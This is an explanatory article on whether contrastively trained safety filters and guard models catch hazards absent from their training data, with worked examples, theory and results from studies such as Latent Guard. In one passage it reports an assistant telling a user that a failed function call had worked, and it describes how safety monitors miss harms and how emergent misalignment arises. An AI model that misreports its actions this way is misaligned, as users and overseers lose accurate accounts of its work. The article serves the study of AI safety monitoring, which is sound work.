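# Do contrastively learned safety representations generalize to hazards never seen in training?

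## What a safety representation is and what counts as an unseen hazard

Companies that run chatbots and image generators often use a filter to catch dangerous requests. Some of these filters rely on a safety representation, which is a list of numbers computed from each input that helps tell unsafe inputs from safe ones. Contrastive learning is one way to get such a representation. It trains a neural network, called the encoder, to give similar numbers to examples marked as alike and dissimilar numbers to examples marked as different. Filters of this kind often do well on the harms in their training data. It is much less clear how well they do on harms missing from that data, and no developer can list every harm in advance.

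Suppose a developer trains an encoder on requests for weapons and malware, along with many safe requests. After release, a user types "How do I put a tracker on my ex's car without her noticing?" Nothing in the training data dealt with stalking, but the encoder still turns the request into numbers, and a filter has to use those numbers to classify the request as safe or unsafe. The result depends on what the encoder learned from the weapons and malware examples, and it could have learned several different things that fit their labels.

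### Embeddings and contrastive losses

The list of numbers is an embedding, a point in a space with perhaps 128 dimensions. Cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, is a common measure of how alike two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Many encoders scale every embedding to length one, so the dot product alone gives the cosine similarity.

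Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the embeddings are badly arranged. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face recognition system with the triplet loss, which compares three examples at a time:

$$L = \sum_i \big[\, \|f(a_i) - f(p_i)\|^2 - \|f(a_i) - f(n_i)\|^2 + m \,\big]_+$$

Here $i$ numbers the triplets and $f$ is the encoder. The anchor $a_i$ is any example, the positive $p_i$ is an example of the same class, and the negative $n_i$ comes from a different class. The margin $m$, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2, is how much closer to the anchor the positive has to be than the negative. The brackets with the plus sign replace any value below zero with zero.

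In a two-dimensional example with embeddings of length one, a bomb-making request (the anchor) is at (1, 0), a ransomware request (the positive) is at (0.8, 0.6), and a harmless question about the history of bombs (the negative) is at (0.96, 0.28). The squared distance from the anchor is 0.40 to the positive and 0.08 to the negative, so the loss is 0.40 − 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.52. The encoder has put the history question close to the bomb-making request, presumably because both mention bombs. If training moves the history question to (0.6, −0.8), its squared distance from the anchor grows to 0.80. The sum is then −0.20, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects the encoder.

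Triplets that are satisfied from the start have no effect, so the choice of examples matters a lot. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) applied a triplet loss to a language model's internal states and deliberately generated hard negatives, which are harmful states that closely resemble benign ones.

The supervised contrastive loss uses a whole batch of examples at once. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, define it as

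$$L = -\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log q_{ip}, \qquad q_{ip} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k / \tau)}$$

where $i$ runs over the examples in the batch, $k$ runs over all the examples except $i$, and $z_i$ is the length-one embedding of example $i$. $P(i)$ contains the other examples with the same label as $i$, and $n_i$ is their number. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, 0.1 in their experiments; a low value makes small differences in similarity count for more. The fraction $q_{ip}$ is the share of the anchor's total similarity that goes to one same-label example. In the bomb example that share is 17% before the history question moves and 88% after, and the anchor's part of the loss falls from 1.78 to 0.13. Khosla and colleagues show that the triplet loss is the special case with one positive and one negative.

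Neither formula determines which examples count as alike. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) treats any two harmful inputs as a matching pair, so inputs about weapons and malware should end up together. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) matches two inputs only if they present the same underlying case with the same label, such as one privacy leak written both as a prompt and as a log of an AI agent's actions. It treats two unrelated harms as negatives for each other. Both methods use safety labels and a contrastive loss, but only Qiu and Li's directly trains the model to place all harmful inputs in a common region.

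### Probes, prototypes and the difference of means

At each layer, a language model also computes an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a linear probe, which is a direction $w$ that scores an activation $h$ by the dot product $w \cdot h$.

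The simplest way to get $w$ from a contrast is to subtract a safe example from an unsafe one, which gives a direction. Averaging over all such pairs gives $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, the mean of the unsafe class minus the mean of the safe class, and requires no training.

Classification by prototype leads to the same direction. A prototype is a point that stands for a class, and Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use the mean of the class's embeddings. A new input gets the class of the nearest prototype. Snell and colleagues expand the squared distance and find that this is a linear rule. With an unsafe prototype $c_1$ and a safe prototype $c_0$, an embedding $z$ counts as unsafe when

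$$(c_1 - c_0) \cdot z > \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|c_1\|^2 - \|c_0\|^2\big)$$

so the probe direction is again the difference of means. Qiu and Li's detector is a little more flexible. It splits each class into clusters and measures cosine distance to the nearest cluster centre on either side.

After training in the bomb example, the unsafe prototype is (0.9, 0.3), the safe one is (0.6, −0.8), the direction is (0.3, 1.1) and the threshold is −0.05. If the encoder puts the stalking request at (0, 1), the request scores 1.1 and the filter catches it, but at (0, −1) it scores −1.1 and passes as safe. The triplet loss is zero in both cases because no triplet contains a stalking request.

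A difference of means doesn't account for how widely the examples in each class scatter. Suppose the classes differ by 3 on a noisy coordinate with variance 9, and by 1 on a steady coordinate with variance 0.1. The difference of means, (3, 1), gives more weight to the noisy coordinate. The Fisher discriminant, which Sadeghi and Becker compare with it, corrects for the scatter within each class and gives roughly (0.3, 10). A logistic-regression probe instead fits its direction to all the training activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe can separate classes even when their means are a poor guide. Both methods help on data like the training data, but neither removes a misleading cue that accompanied the unsafe label there, and a better-fitted probe may give such a cue more weight.

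### Three rules that fit the same labels

Imagine that the unsafe training requests all happened to begin with "How do I", while the safe ones did not. At least three rules would then sort every training example correctly. One relies on a surface correlate, the opening words. Another is the union of known hazards: it flags a request if it concerns weapons or if it concerns malware, and has no notion of what the two have in common. The third is a general concept of harm to people. They come apart on new requests:

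| New request | Opening words | Weapons or malware | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I put a tracker on my ex's car without her noticing?" | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| "My ex blocked me and moved. I need her new address." | safe | safe | unsafe |
| "How do I put a tracker on my own car?" | unsafe | safe | safe |
| "How do I install spyware on my ex's phone?" | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

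A filter that catches the original stalking request may therefore have learned nothing about harm. The question about one's own car can show whether the filter is using the opening-words rule. This question is a matched negative, a safe example that shares the topic and form of an unsafe one but lacks what makes it unsafe. The spyware request can't distinguish the union of known hazards from a general concept, because it involves both stalking and malware. A benchmark full of such overlaps would make the union look like a general concept. Real encoders probably learn some mixture of the three. They may also lose a feature that would have revealed the new hazard, which researchers call feature suppression.

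A model can also learn misleading cues for the safe label. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, which labels conversations as safe or unsafe. In its training data, all function calls (requests from the AI assistant to another program) succeeded, and every conversation containing one was labeled "safe". In a later conversation, a call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked. The guard model labeled this conversation safe, having in effect learned that conversations with function calls are safe. It was not trained with a contrastive loss, but a model trained with one could learn the same cue from these labels.

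### Kinds of novelty

Researchers use "generalization" for several different things, and success at one says little about the others. An input can be new in at least five ways:

- new wording, such as a malware request with synonyms in place of the usual terms;
- a new attack style, such as the word-substitution ciphers in one of Qiu and Li's test sets, which hide a request from filters;
- a new format, such as a conversation or an agent's log where training had only single prompts;
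- a new harm category, such as stalking after training on weapons and malware;
- a new failure type, where the user may have asked for nothing wrong and the assistant misbehaves in a way that no training label covered, such as lying about a function call.

A hazard counts as unseen only if its harm category or failure type was absent from training, so a reworded malware request doesn't count if the training data included malware requests. Pham and colleagues call an input unseen when its interface differs from the training data, such as in the layout of the log or the safety policy in force. A good result on their "unseen" inputs can therefore involve harms that were already in the training data. Datasets also tend to differ in several of these ways at once, in which case a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to any one difference.

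An "unseen" hazard is one that is absent from the safety training data. The underlying language model was almost certainly pretrained on text about stalking. Feng and colleagues accept that their own benchmark has this kind of overlap with pretraining, but argue that guard models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from the later, labeled training. That seems reasonable, but success on an unseen hazard may then come as much from the pretrained model as from the contrastive training.

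Unseen hazards also differ in whether anyone has thought of them by the time the filter runs. An operator who reads about stalking in the news can write a description of it, and the encoder then only has to compare requests with that description. Snell and colleagues build prototypes for classes without examples in this way, and Latent Guard, a filter for image prompts by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), lets operators add concepts to a blocklist without retraining. FaceNet's success with new people also came from comparing inputs. Schroff and colleagues held out about a million photographs of people absent from training, but they tested whether the system could match two photographs of the same person, not whether it could pick out a dangerous stranger.

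If nobody foresaw a hazard, the encoder has to place the request on the unsafe side without a description of the hazard to compare it against. An encoder's performance on named hazards is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle unforeseen ones. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) make almost the same distinction for classifiers in general in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*. Their "unknown known" classes have a description but no training examples, while their "unknown unknown" classes have neither.

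### Measuring detection

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working filter needs one, so Feng and colleagues measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate. For a score $S(x)$ and a tolerated rate $\alpha$, they choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that a share $\alpha$ of familiar safe conversations scores above it. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that score above $t_\alpha$. They use $\alpha = 0.01$, which at a million safe conversations a day would still mean 10,000 false alarms.

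A filter can have a high AUROC and still have zero recall at the false-positive rate its users tolerate. Suppose it scores 10,000 safe conversations and 100 unsafe ones. If 300 of the safe ones, perhaps crime fiction, score above every unsafe conversation and the other 9,700 score below every unsafe one, the AUROC is 0.97. But a threshold that flags only 1% of safe conversations falls within those 300 and catches no unsafe ones. At a tolerated rate of 3%, the same filter catches them all. Real guard models can be nearly as sensitive to the choice of false-positive rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that one guard, tested on 105 requests it should have flagged, caught none at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 24% at 1% and 68% at 10%.

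A threshold can also fail because the scores shift. Suppose safe inputs score between 0.1 and 0.3, unsafe ones score between 0.5 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.4. If a new format adds 0.35 to every score, the AUROC is still 1.0 because every unsafe input still scores higher than every safe one, but the filter flags every input.

Qiu and Li found a similar problem in a test on 896 conversations, 328 of them benign. On complete prompts, their prototype detector had an AUROC of 0.96 after the first phase of training, and an ordinary classifier on the same embeddings had 0.98. They then replayed the conversations turn by turn with the same thresholds, flagging a conversation if any turn set off the detector. Both methods flagged all 328 benign conversations. After five more rounds of training, the prototype detector's AUROC on complete prompts was still about 0.96, but the threshold chosen on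 validation data had risen from 0.25 to 0.60. Given the conversation so far as input, the detector now flagged 22% of the benign conversations and missed 4% of the harmful ones. Qiu and Li do not report an AUROC for the replay, so the scores may also have separated harmful from benign conversations less well there. Flagging a conversation on any single turn also creates many chances for a false alarm.

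## What contrastive training guarantees and what it leaves open

A low contrastive loss guarantees that the encoder has placed training examples with the same label close together and kept the two labels apart, but it doesn't constrain which features the encoder uses to do so. Even at the lowest possible loss, the encoder may ignore some features that could distinguish examples (feature suppression) or map a whole class to nearly one point (class collapse).

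### Feature suppression

Most of the theory of suppression concerns self-supervised contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The positive is an altered copy of the anchor, such as a different crop of the same photograph, and the negatives are other examples from the data. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, treat each input as a combination of independent features, such as colour and shape. An encoder suppresses shape if the distribution of its embeddings is the same for every shape, so that nobody could tell circles from squares by their embeddings. It distinguishes shape if the embeddings of different shapes always fall in separate regions.

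Their first proposition is that, for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and an encoder that distinguishes it can both reach the minimum loss. The proof assumes that each feature is spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embeddings, and that the number of negatives goes to infinity. The loss then has two parts. One is smallest when both copies of an input get the same embedding, and the other when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. An encoder that outputs only the colour satisfies both conditions, because the two copies have the same colour and the colours are evenly spread. An encoder that outputs only the shape satisfies them too. Further training can't repair the colour-only encoder, because its loss is already at the minimum.

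Real features are neither independent nor uniform, but Robinson and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. They trained 33 encoders on artificial images drawn from ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with lower loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture.

The choice of negatives affects which features an encoder learns. Suppose the anchor, the positive and all the negatives are red. Colour then doesn't help to find the positive, and Robinson and colleagues show in their second proposition that, under the same assumptions, every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses colour. In their experiments, harder negatives led encoders to represent shape and texture better but colour worse. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, use this effect in a training method. They cluster the embeddings, train again with negatives from the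 anchor's own cluster, and join the old and new embeddings to keep the early features. To measure suppression, they also tested a standard method called SimCLR on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object. Its embeddings identified 99% of the digits but only 10% of the objects, which is chance for ten classes.

A newer experiment is closer to the situation of a safety filter, because it starts from a pretrained model. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, attached trainable audio components to a frozen model and trained them to match sound clips with captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised accuracy at spotting keywords from 13% to 89%, but accuracy at recognizing emotion fell from 35% to 21%. Tonmoy then tried two remedies:

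- 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or a vocal sound, such as a man yelling with ducks in the background, changed emotion accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.
- 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotions raised it to 51%.

The encoder could tell the first set of clips apart by the ducks, so it didn't have to use the tone of voice. To rule out a difference in the recordings, Tonmoy kept the first set's audio and made its captions nearly identical except for the emotion. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points. Grouping clips with similar captions alone did not help.

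If text encoders behave the same way, a dataset of weapons requests and gardening questions will mostly teach an encoder the vocabulary of weapons, even if the harm is carefully labeled. A harmless question about the history of bombs is more useful, because the encoder can't distinguish it from a bomb-making request by vocabulary alone.

Whether a feature has been lost also depends on how one tries to read it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, define suppression relative to a list of target features $h_1, \ldots, h_q$ chosen in advance. For an encoder $f$, the error of the best linear readout of $h_j$ is

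$$e_j(f) = \inf_a \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_j(X) - a \cdot (f(X) - \mathbb{E}f(X))\big)^2\Big]$$

and the encoder suppresses something on the list if any $e_j$ is above zero. This is a strict standard, and an embedding can fail it while containing all the information. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and a request is harmful exactly when they have the same sign. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear readout predicts the same value for all of them, although a small neural network could recover the answer perfectly. A linear probe that fails on a new hazard therefore doesn't prove that the encoder has discarded the relevant information.

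### Class collapse

Filters trained on safety labels usually have the supervised loss, in which all examples with the same label attract each other. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out which arrangement minimizes it. They assume that each of $K$ classes has the same number of examples, that the embeddings lie on a sphere in a space of at least $K-1$ dimensions, and that the encoder is flexible enough to put the training examples anywhere on that sphere. The loss then reaches its minimum if and only if two conditions hold:

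- all training examples of a class share a single point;
- the class points form a regular simplex, meaning that they are all equally far apart and centred on the origin.

With only a safe and an unsafe class, the simplex is a pair of opposite points. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same geometry for a related supervised loss. Graf and colleagues also prove it for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, when embedding length is bounded. Class collapse is therefore not unique to contrastive learning.

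The theorem holds whatever the labels mean. If a random half of the prompts were labeled unsafe, the minimum would still place the two classes at opposite points, but it would be harder to reach. When Graf and colleagues flipped image labels at random, the number of training steps needed to fit them grew faster than linearly with the share of flipped labels under the contrastive loss, and about linearly under cross-entropy. So the contrastive loss seems to resist labels that follow no pattern. This gives little protection against surface cues, because they are patterns and often easy to learn.

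Graf and colleagues' result covers only training examples. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked what happens to new ones. In their example, the classes are dogs and cats, and fluffiness is a subclass feature that carries no information about the label. They assume a linear encoder, the spectral contrastive loss, training data in which all combinations of features are equally common, and far more input dimensions than the square of the number of training examples, counting altered copies. With high probability, some encoders that minimize the loss separate dogs from cats and also preserve fluffiness, which a linear classifier can read from new examples almost perfectly. The minimizer with the smallest weights also separates dogs from cats but discards fluffiness, so no linear classifier on its embeddings can detect it better than by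 guessing. This last result is exact if the fluffiness feature averages zero; otherwise a trace of fluffiness remains, which shrinks as the data grow.

Xue and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, gradient descent learns the subclass feature early in training. In their simulations, it later unlearned the feature. When they trained an image network on 20 broad classes, its accuracy on the 100 subclasses similarly rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the training algorithm's bias toward simple solutions causes the unlearning.

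For a safety filter, secrecy could play the role of fluffiness. Suppose half of the weapons and malware requests mention secrecy, and so do half of the safe requests, which include questions about surprise parties. Secrecy then doesn't help predict the label, so the smallest-weight solution drops it. The embedding of a request to track an ex "without her noticing" would therefore lack one of the best clues that the request is harmful. An operator who later collects examples of stalking and fits a new linear probe to the same embeddings can't recover that clue.

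Mixing in some of the self-supervised loss can prevent complete collapse. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give the self-supervised part a weight $\alpha$ and the supervised part a weight $1-\alpha$, and derive exactly how large $\alpha$ has to be. For two classes of $n$ examples and temperature $\tau$, the optimal embeddings avoid collapse if and only if

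$$\alpha > \frac{2n - 1 + e^{2/\tau}}{n\,(1 + e^{2/\tau})}$$

With 1,000 examples in each class, the threshold is about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.1, 3.7% at 0.5 and 24% at 1. The proof requires nearly as many embedding dimensions as there are examples, but the theory also matched experiments with 128 dimensions. In those experiments, $n$ was the number of examples per class in a batch, so smaller batches require a larger $\alpha$.

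Contrastive training can avoid collapse without grouping harmful requests by type. In Lee and colleagues' optimal arrangement, all pairs of examples from the same class are equally similar, so two ransomware requests are as far apart as a ransomware request and a bomb-making request. If a real encoder does group requests by type, the grouping comes from its architecture, data or pretraining.

Adding a self-supervised loss also seems to bring only a modest practical benefit. Lee and colleagues trained image encoders on 100 classes and tested them on eleven other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 63.1% with the self-supervised loss alone and 69.1% with an equal mix of the two. For each test, they fitted a new classifier to labeled examples from the new dataset, but a filter facing an unseen hazard has no such examples.

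### An example with 2,000 prompts

Take a training set of 500 weapons requests, 500 malware requests and 1,000 safe prompts. Every unsafe prompt begins with "How do I" and no safe prompt does. An encoder could follow the opening words, the union of known hazards or a general concept of harm. Suppose that in each case it sends the prompts its rule flags to one point and all the others to the opposite point. The three encoders produce identical embeddings for all 2,000 prompts and therefore have identical losses. With a temperature of 0.1 and all the prompts in one batch, the supervised contrastive loss averages 6.91 per prompt. By Graf and colleagues' theorem no encoder can do better. (The minimum isn't zero because each prompt has to divide its similarity among 999 others with the same label.)

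The developer now rewrites 200 of the safe prompts to begin with "How do I", as in "How do I renew my passport?" The opening-words encoder groups them with the unsafe prompts, and its average loss rises to 10.13. The other two encoders' average losses stay at 6.91. The developer later adds 100 fraud requests, which are labeled unsafe and also begin with "How do I".

| Training data | Errors: opening words | Errors: weapons or malware | Errors: general harm |
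|---|---|---|---|
| Cue on unsafe prompts only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue also on 200 safe prompts | 200 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| 100 fraud requests added | 200 (9.5%) | 100 (4.8%) | 0 |

With an error rate of 10%, the opening words are a worse rule, but the trained model may still rely on them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a small two-layer network trained with the logistic loss, not a contrastive one. The true label depends on whether two of the $d$ inputs have the same sign, and a third input is a shortcut that gives the wrong label in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut works and to 0% where it fails. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

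LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that, when $\lambda$ stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut. In one simulation with $\lambda = 0.1$, the same share as in the 2,000-prompt example, the shortcut grew first and then strongly suppressed the true signal. For the developer, 200 counterexamples would probably help, but slowly, and a handful would probably do very little.

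A linear probe on top of the encoder adds a bias of its own. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on large weights makes a probe rely more on directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. If the opening words move the embedding further than harm does, the probe will rely on the opening words even when harm is clearly encoded. Whitening rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and it can be applied without knowing what the cue is.

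Holstege and colleagues also derive the weights of a whitened probe on simulated data with more dimensions than examples. By their formula, the true feature influences the score about 46 times as much as the cue when the cue is wrong in 10% of examples and noise is as low as in their simulations. The two influences become equal as the share of these counterexamples goes to zero, so whitening needs some counterexamples to favor the true feature.

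### What matched negatives can identify

Adding more safe prompts, however many, would not break the tie between the last two rules in the second row of the table. Let $H$ be the set of all harmful prompts and $K \subseteq H$ the harmful prompts that belong to the trained hazards. Every unsafe training prompt is in both $K$ and $H$, and every safe training prompt is in neither. A rule that flags exactly $K$ therefore agrees with a rule that flags exactly $H$ on the whole training set. The two rules disagree only on harmful prompts outside $K$, which come from unseen hazards.

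Matched negatives can rule out surface cues and sharpen the union, but because they are safe prompts, they can never favour the general concept over the union. The safe question "How do I remove ransomware from my laptop?" rules out a crude rule that flags every mention of malware, but not a rule that recognizes requests to *write* malware. Matched negatives may also help indirectly. An encoder that has to separate writing ransomware from removing it might come to represent the intention to damage someone, which would carry over to other harms. But it might instead represent only writing malware, which fits the labels equally well.

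Matching every comparison by topic could make the encoder suppress the topic. The second proposition of Robinson and colleagues suggests this would happen if the anchor, the positive and the negatives all concerned malware. A filter may need the topic later, for instance when an operator wants stricter thresholds for weapons than for petty fraud.

Training on more hazards can affect the choice between $K$ and $H$. The 100 fraud requests rule out the union of weapons and malware, but the union of weapons, malware and fraud fits the data as well as the general concept does. Each new hazard makes the union that fits longer. With fifty hazards, the union needs fifty separate detectors while the general concept still needs one, so a learner that prefers simple rules might at some point switch to the general concept. When it switches depends on how simple harm is for that particular encoder to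 compute, and none of these theorems gives a number.

The developer could instead keep the fraud requests out of training and use those that involve neither weapons nor malware to test which rule the encoder learned. This test would be much more informative than another thousand matched negatives, but the encoder could still succeed on fraud by detecting something that fraud and malware requests share, such as talk of passwords.

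### Do pretrained encoders already contain the concept?

However, the encoder may have already learned a concept of harm in pretraining. Contrastive training would then only have to find that concept, and might do so sooner than it could learn separate hazards and combine them.

Earlier research supports the general mechanism. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes Hermann and Lampinen's finding that image models, given two equally predictive features, usually favoured the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarizes a similar finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a language model's decisions depends on how easily it can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. A model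 is therefore more likely to rely on harm, rather than "weapons or malware", if harm is easier to extract.

Surface cues are also easy to extract. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) reports that word length, capitalization and punctuation were already linearly readable in a pretrained text encoder, and that contrastive fine-tuning did not make them easier to read. Yet two methods of comparing texts using the encoder's representations differed fourfold in performance, probably because they used the same features differently. Finding a concept of harm in a pretrained encoder therefore does not show that the filter uses it.

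*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) shows that a model can represent a feature without relying on it. Researchers pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, then fine-tuned them on labels that fit both a linguistic rule and a surface rule. Models with little pretraining represented the linguistic feature but still tended to use the surface one. Only models with more pretraining tended to use the linguistic rule.

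Prompting experiments show that when two features both fit the labels, the one a model prefers varies with the task. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two GPT-3 models by giving them examples of this kind. When sentiment competed with sentence length or with a particular word, both models mostly followed sentiment. They had no clear preference on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity and the one closest to safety. The models are old, and the experiment involved no contrastive training.

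The best evidence for the reply comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. The narrow data fit both a narrow rule and a general one, much as the safety labels do. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that separate fine-tuning runs converged on the same linear representation of general misalignment. The general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to perturbations. To get the narrow solution, the researchers had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs had shifted. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post on the same work, adds that the model reverted to the general solution when training continued without the penalty. Researchers still don't know why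 pretraining produces a general concept of misalignment.

These experiments concern what a model writes, and an encoder that classifies prompts may behave differently. Surface properties also affected the results in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), where differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to cure the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

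It is also unclear how much pretraining contributes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting with fully controlled training data. More pretraining on the misaligned variant of the data had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task. For a hard task, it raised the ratio of spread to the effect on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37. Harm to people is presumably closer to the hard task, so the encoder's pretraining data could matter a good deal. The reply is therefore plausible, but it is a claim about particular encoders and needs to be tested on hazards withheld from training.

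### What to expect on an unseen hazard

Suppose two developers start from the same pretrained encoder and the same 2,000 prompts. One adds 1,000 matched negatives, and the other adds 1,000 unsafe prompts from ten new hazards, all beginning with the cue "How do I". The theory predicts that the first encoder will make fewer mistakes on safe prompts that contain the cue. The second developer's additions reduce the share of the data on which the cue fails, so that encoder may rely on it more. The second encoder could then do worse than the first on a stalking request without the cue, despite being trained on many more kinds of harm. A developer who wants to favour a general concept therefore needs both kinds of data.

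Xue and colleagues' results also suggest that stopping training early may help detect a new hazard when the clue to it is something like secrecy, which is irrelevant to the training labels. This extrapolates from a linear model and image data. Stopping early could fail if the encoder hasn't yet learned to separate the known hazards well.

None of these theorems gives a minimum recall on stalking, because no stalking request enters the loss.

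## Contrastive safety encoders tested on new concepts, datasets and formats

In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained the encoder Latent Guard on 578 harmful concepts and tested it on 145 that were not in the training data. Later tests by Qiu and Li, Pham and colleagues, and Simko and colleagues changed the dataset, the format or the attack instead, while the harms stayed much the same.

### New concepts

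Latent Guard screens prompts for image generators. Liu and colleagues kept the generator's text encoder fixed and trained a small layer on top of it. For training data, they had a language model write prompts around each concept and then rewrite every prompt to remove the harm. For example, "a man gets murdered" could become "a man gets kissed".

Let $c_b$ be the embedding of concept number $b$ in a batch, $u_b$ that of an unsafe prompt about it, and $s_b$ that of the prompt's safe rewrite. Written out, the loss is

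$$L = -\sum_b \log \frac{\exp(c_b \cdot u_b/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c_b \cdot u_j/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(c_b \cdot s_j/\tau)}$$

The loss pulls the murder prompt towards the concept "murder" and pushes all the safe prompts in the batch away from it. It also pushes away unsafe prompts about other concepts, so it doesn't train the encoder to put murder near drug abuse. To screen a new prompt, the filter measures its cosine distance to every concept on a blocklist and blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold.

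For the test on held-out concepts, Liu and colleagues put all 145 of them on the blocklist, so it is a test of named hazards, not unforeseen ones. The AUROCs were:

| Test prompts | Trained concepts | Held-out concepts | Held-out concepts, no safe prompts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the concept word | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.813 |
| Contain a synonym | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.611 |
| Contain an adversarial string | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.617 |

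AUROC fell noticeably from trained to held-out concepts only for prompts that contain the concept word itself, which are easy to catch anyway. A plain search for the listed words classified 89.5% of these held-out prompts correctly, and Latent Guard 86.7%. Synonyms are a better test. Latent Guard classified 82% of those prompts correctly, while the word search managed 48%, slightly worse than guessing. The adversarial strings are less informative because they were optimized to have the same effect on the text encoder as the original word. Latent Guard uses that encoder's output, which may help it recognize them.

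When Liu and colleagues left safe prompts out of the loss, AUROC on synonyms of trained concepts fell from 0.914 to 0.607, and it fell about as much on held-out concepts. Without safe prompts, the loss trains the encoder to distinguish harmful concepts from one another, but not to detect whether a prompt contains one. However, the experiment removed the unrelated safe prompts along with the matched rewrites, so it doesn't show how much the matching contributed.

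Latent Guard seems to have learned to check whether a prompt contains a named concept. After training on only 75 concepts, it still reached an AUROC of 0.884 on held-out concepts, or 0.870 with synonyms. But if stalking isn't on the blocklist, the filter can catch a stalking prompt only if the prompt lies close to a concept that is on the list, perhaps "harassment".

Liu and colleagues tested this situation indirectly by shortening the blocklist without retraining. On Unsafe Diffusion, a public set of image prompts, accuracy fell from 79.4% with all 578 trained concepts on the list to 60.0% with half of them and 54.8% with a tenth. The results on their own test prompts are more puzzling:

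- For trained concepts, a tenth of the list (about 58 concepts) still gave an accuracy of 81.0%, down from 86.8%.
- For held-out concepts, a tenth of the list (about 14 concepts) gave 62.0%, down from 86.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

The trained concepts may be so close together that 58 of them cover most of the rest, or the layer may respond somewhat to anything harmful it saw in training. If it responded to harm in general, it should also have caught many prompts about unlisted held-out concepts, but it evidently missed most of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since 58 concepts cover more ground than 14. A better test would screen the held-out prompts with a blocklist of all 578 trained concepts, as an operator who hadn't foreseen the new ones would do. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

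The held-out concepts are also not very new. Liu and colleagues describe them as "of similar nature" to the trained ones, and both sets came from the same prompt, which asked a language model for many kinds of terms under headings such as hate and violence. For example, the encoder was tested on "shoot" after training on "physical abuse". Testing whether it can recognize a new category of harm would require withholding every violent concept from training.

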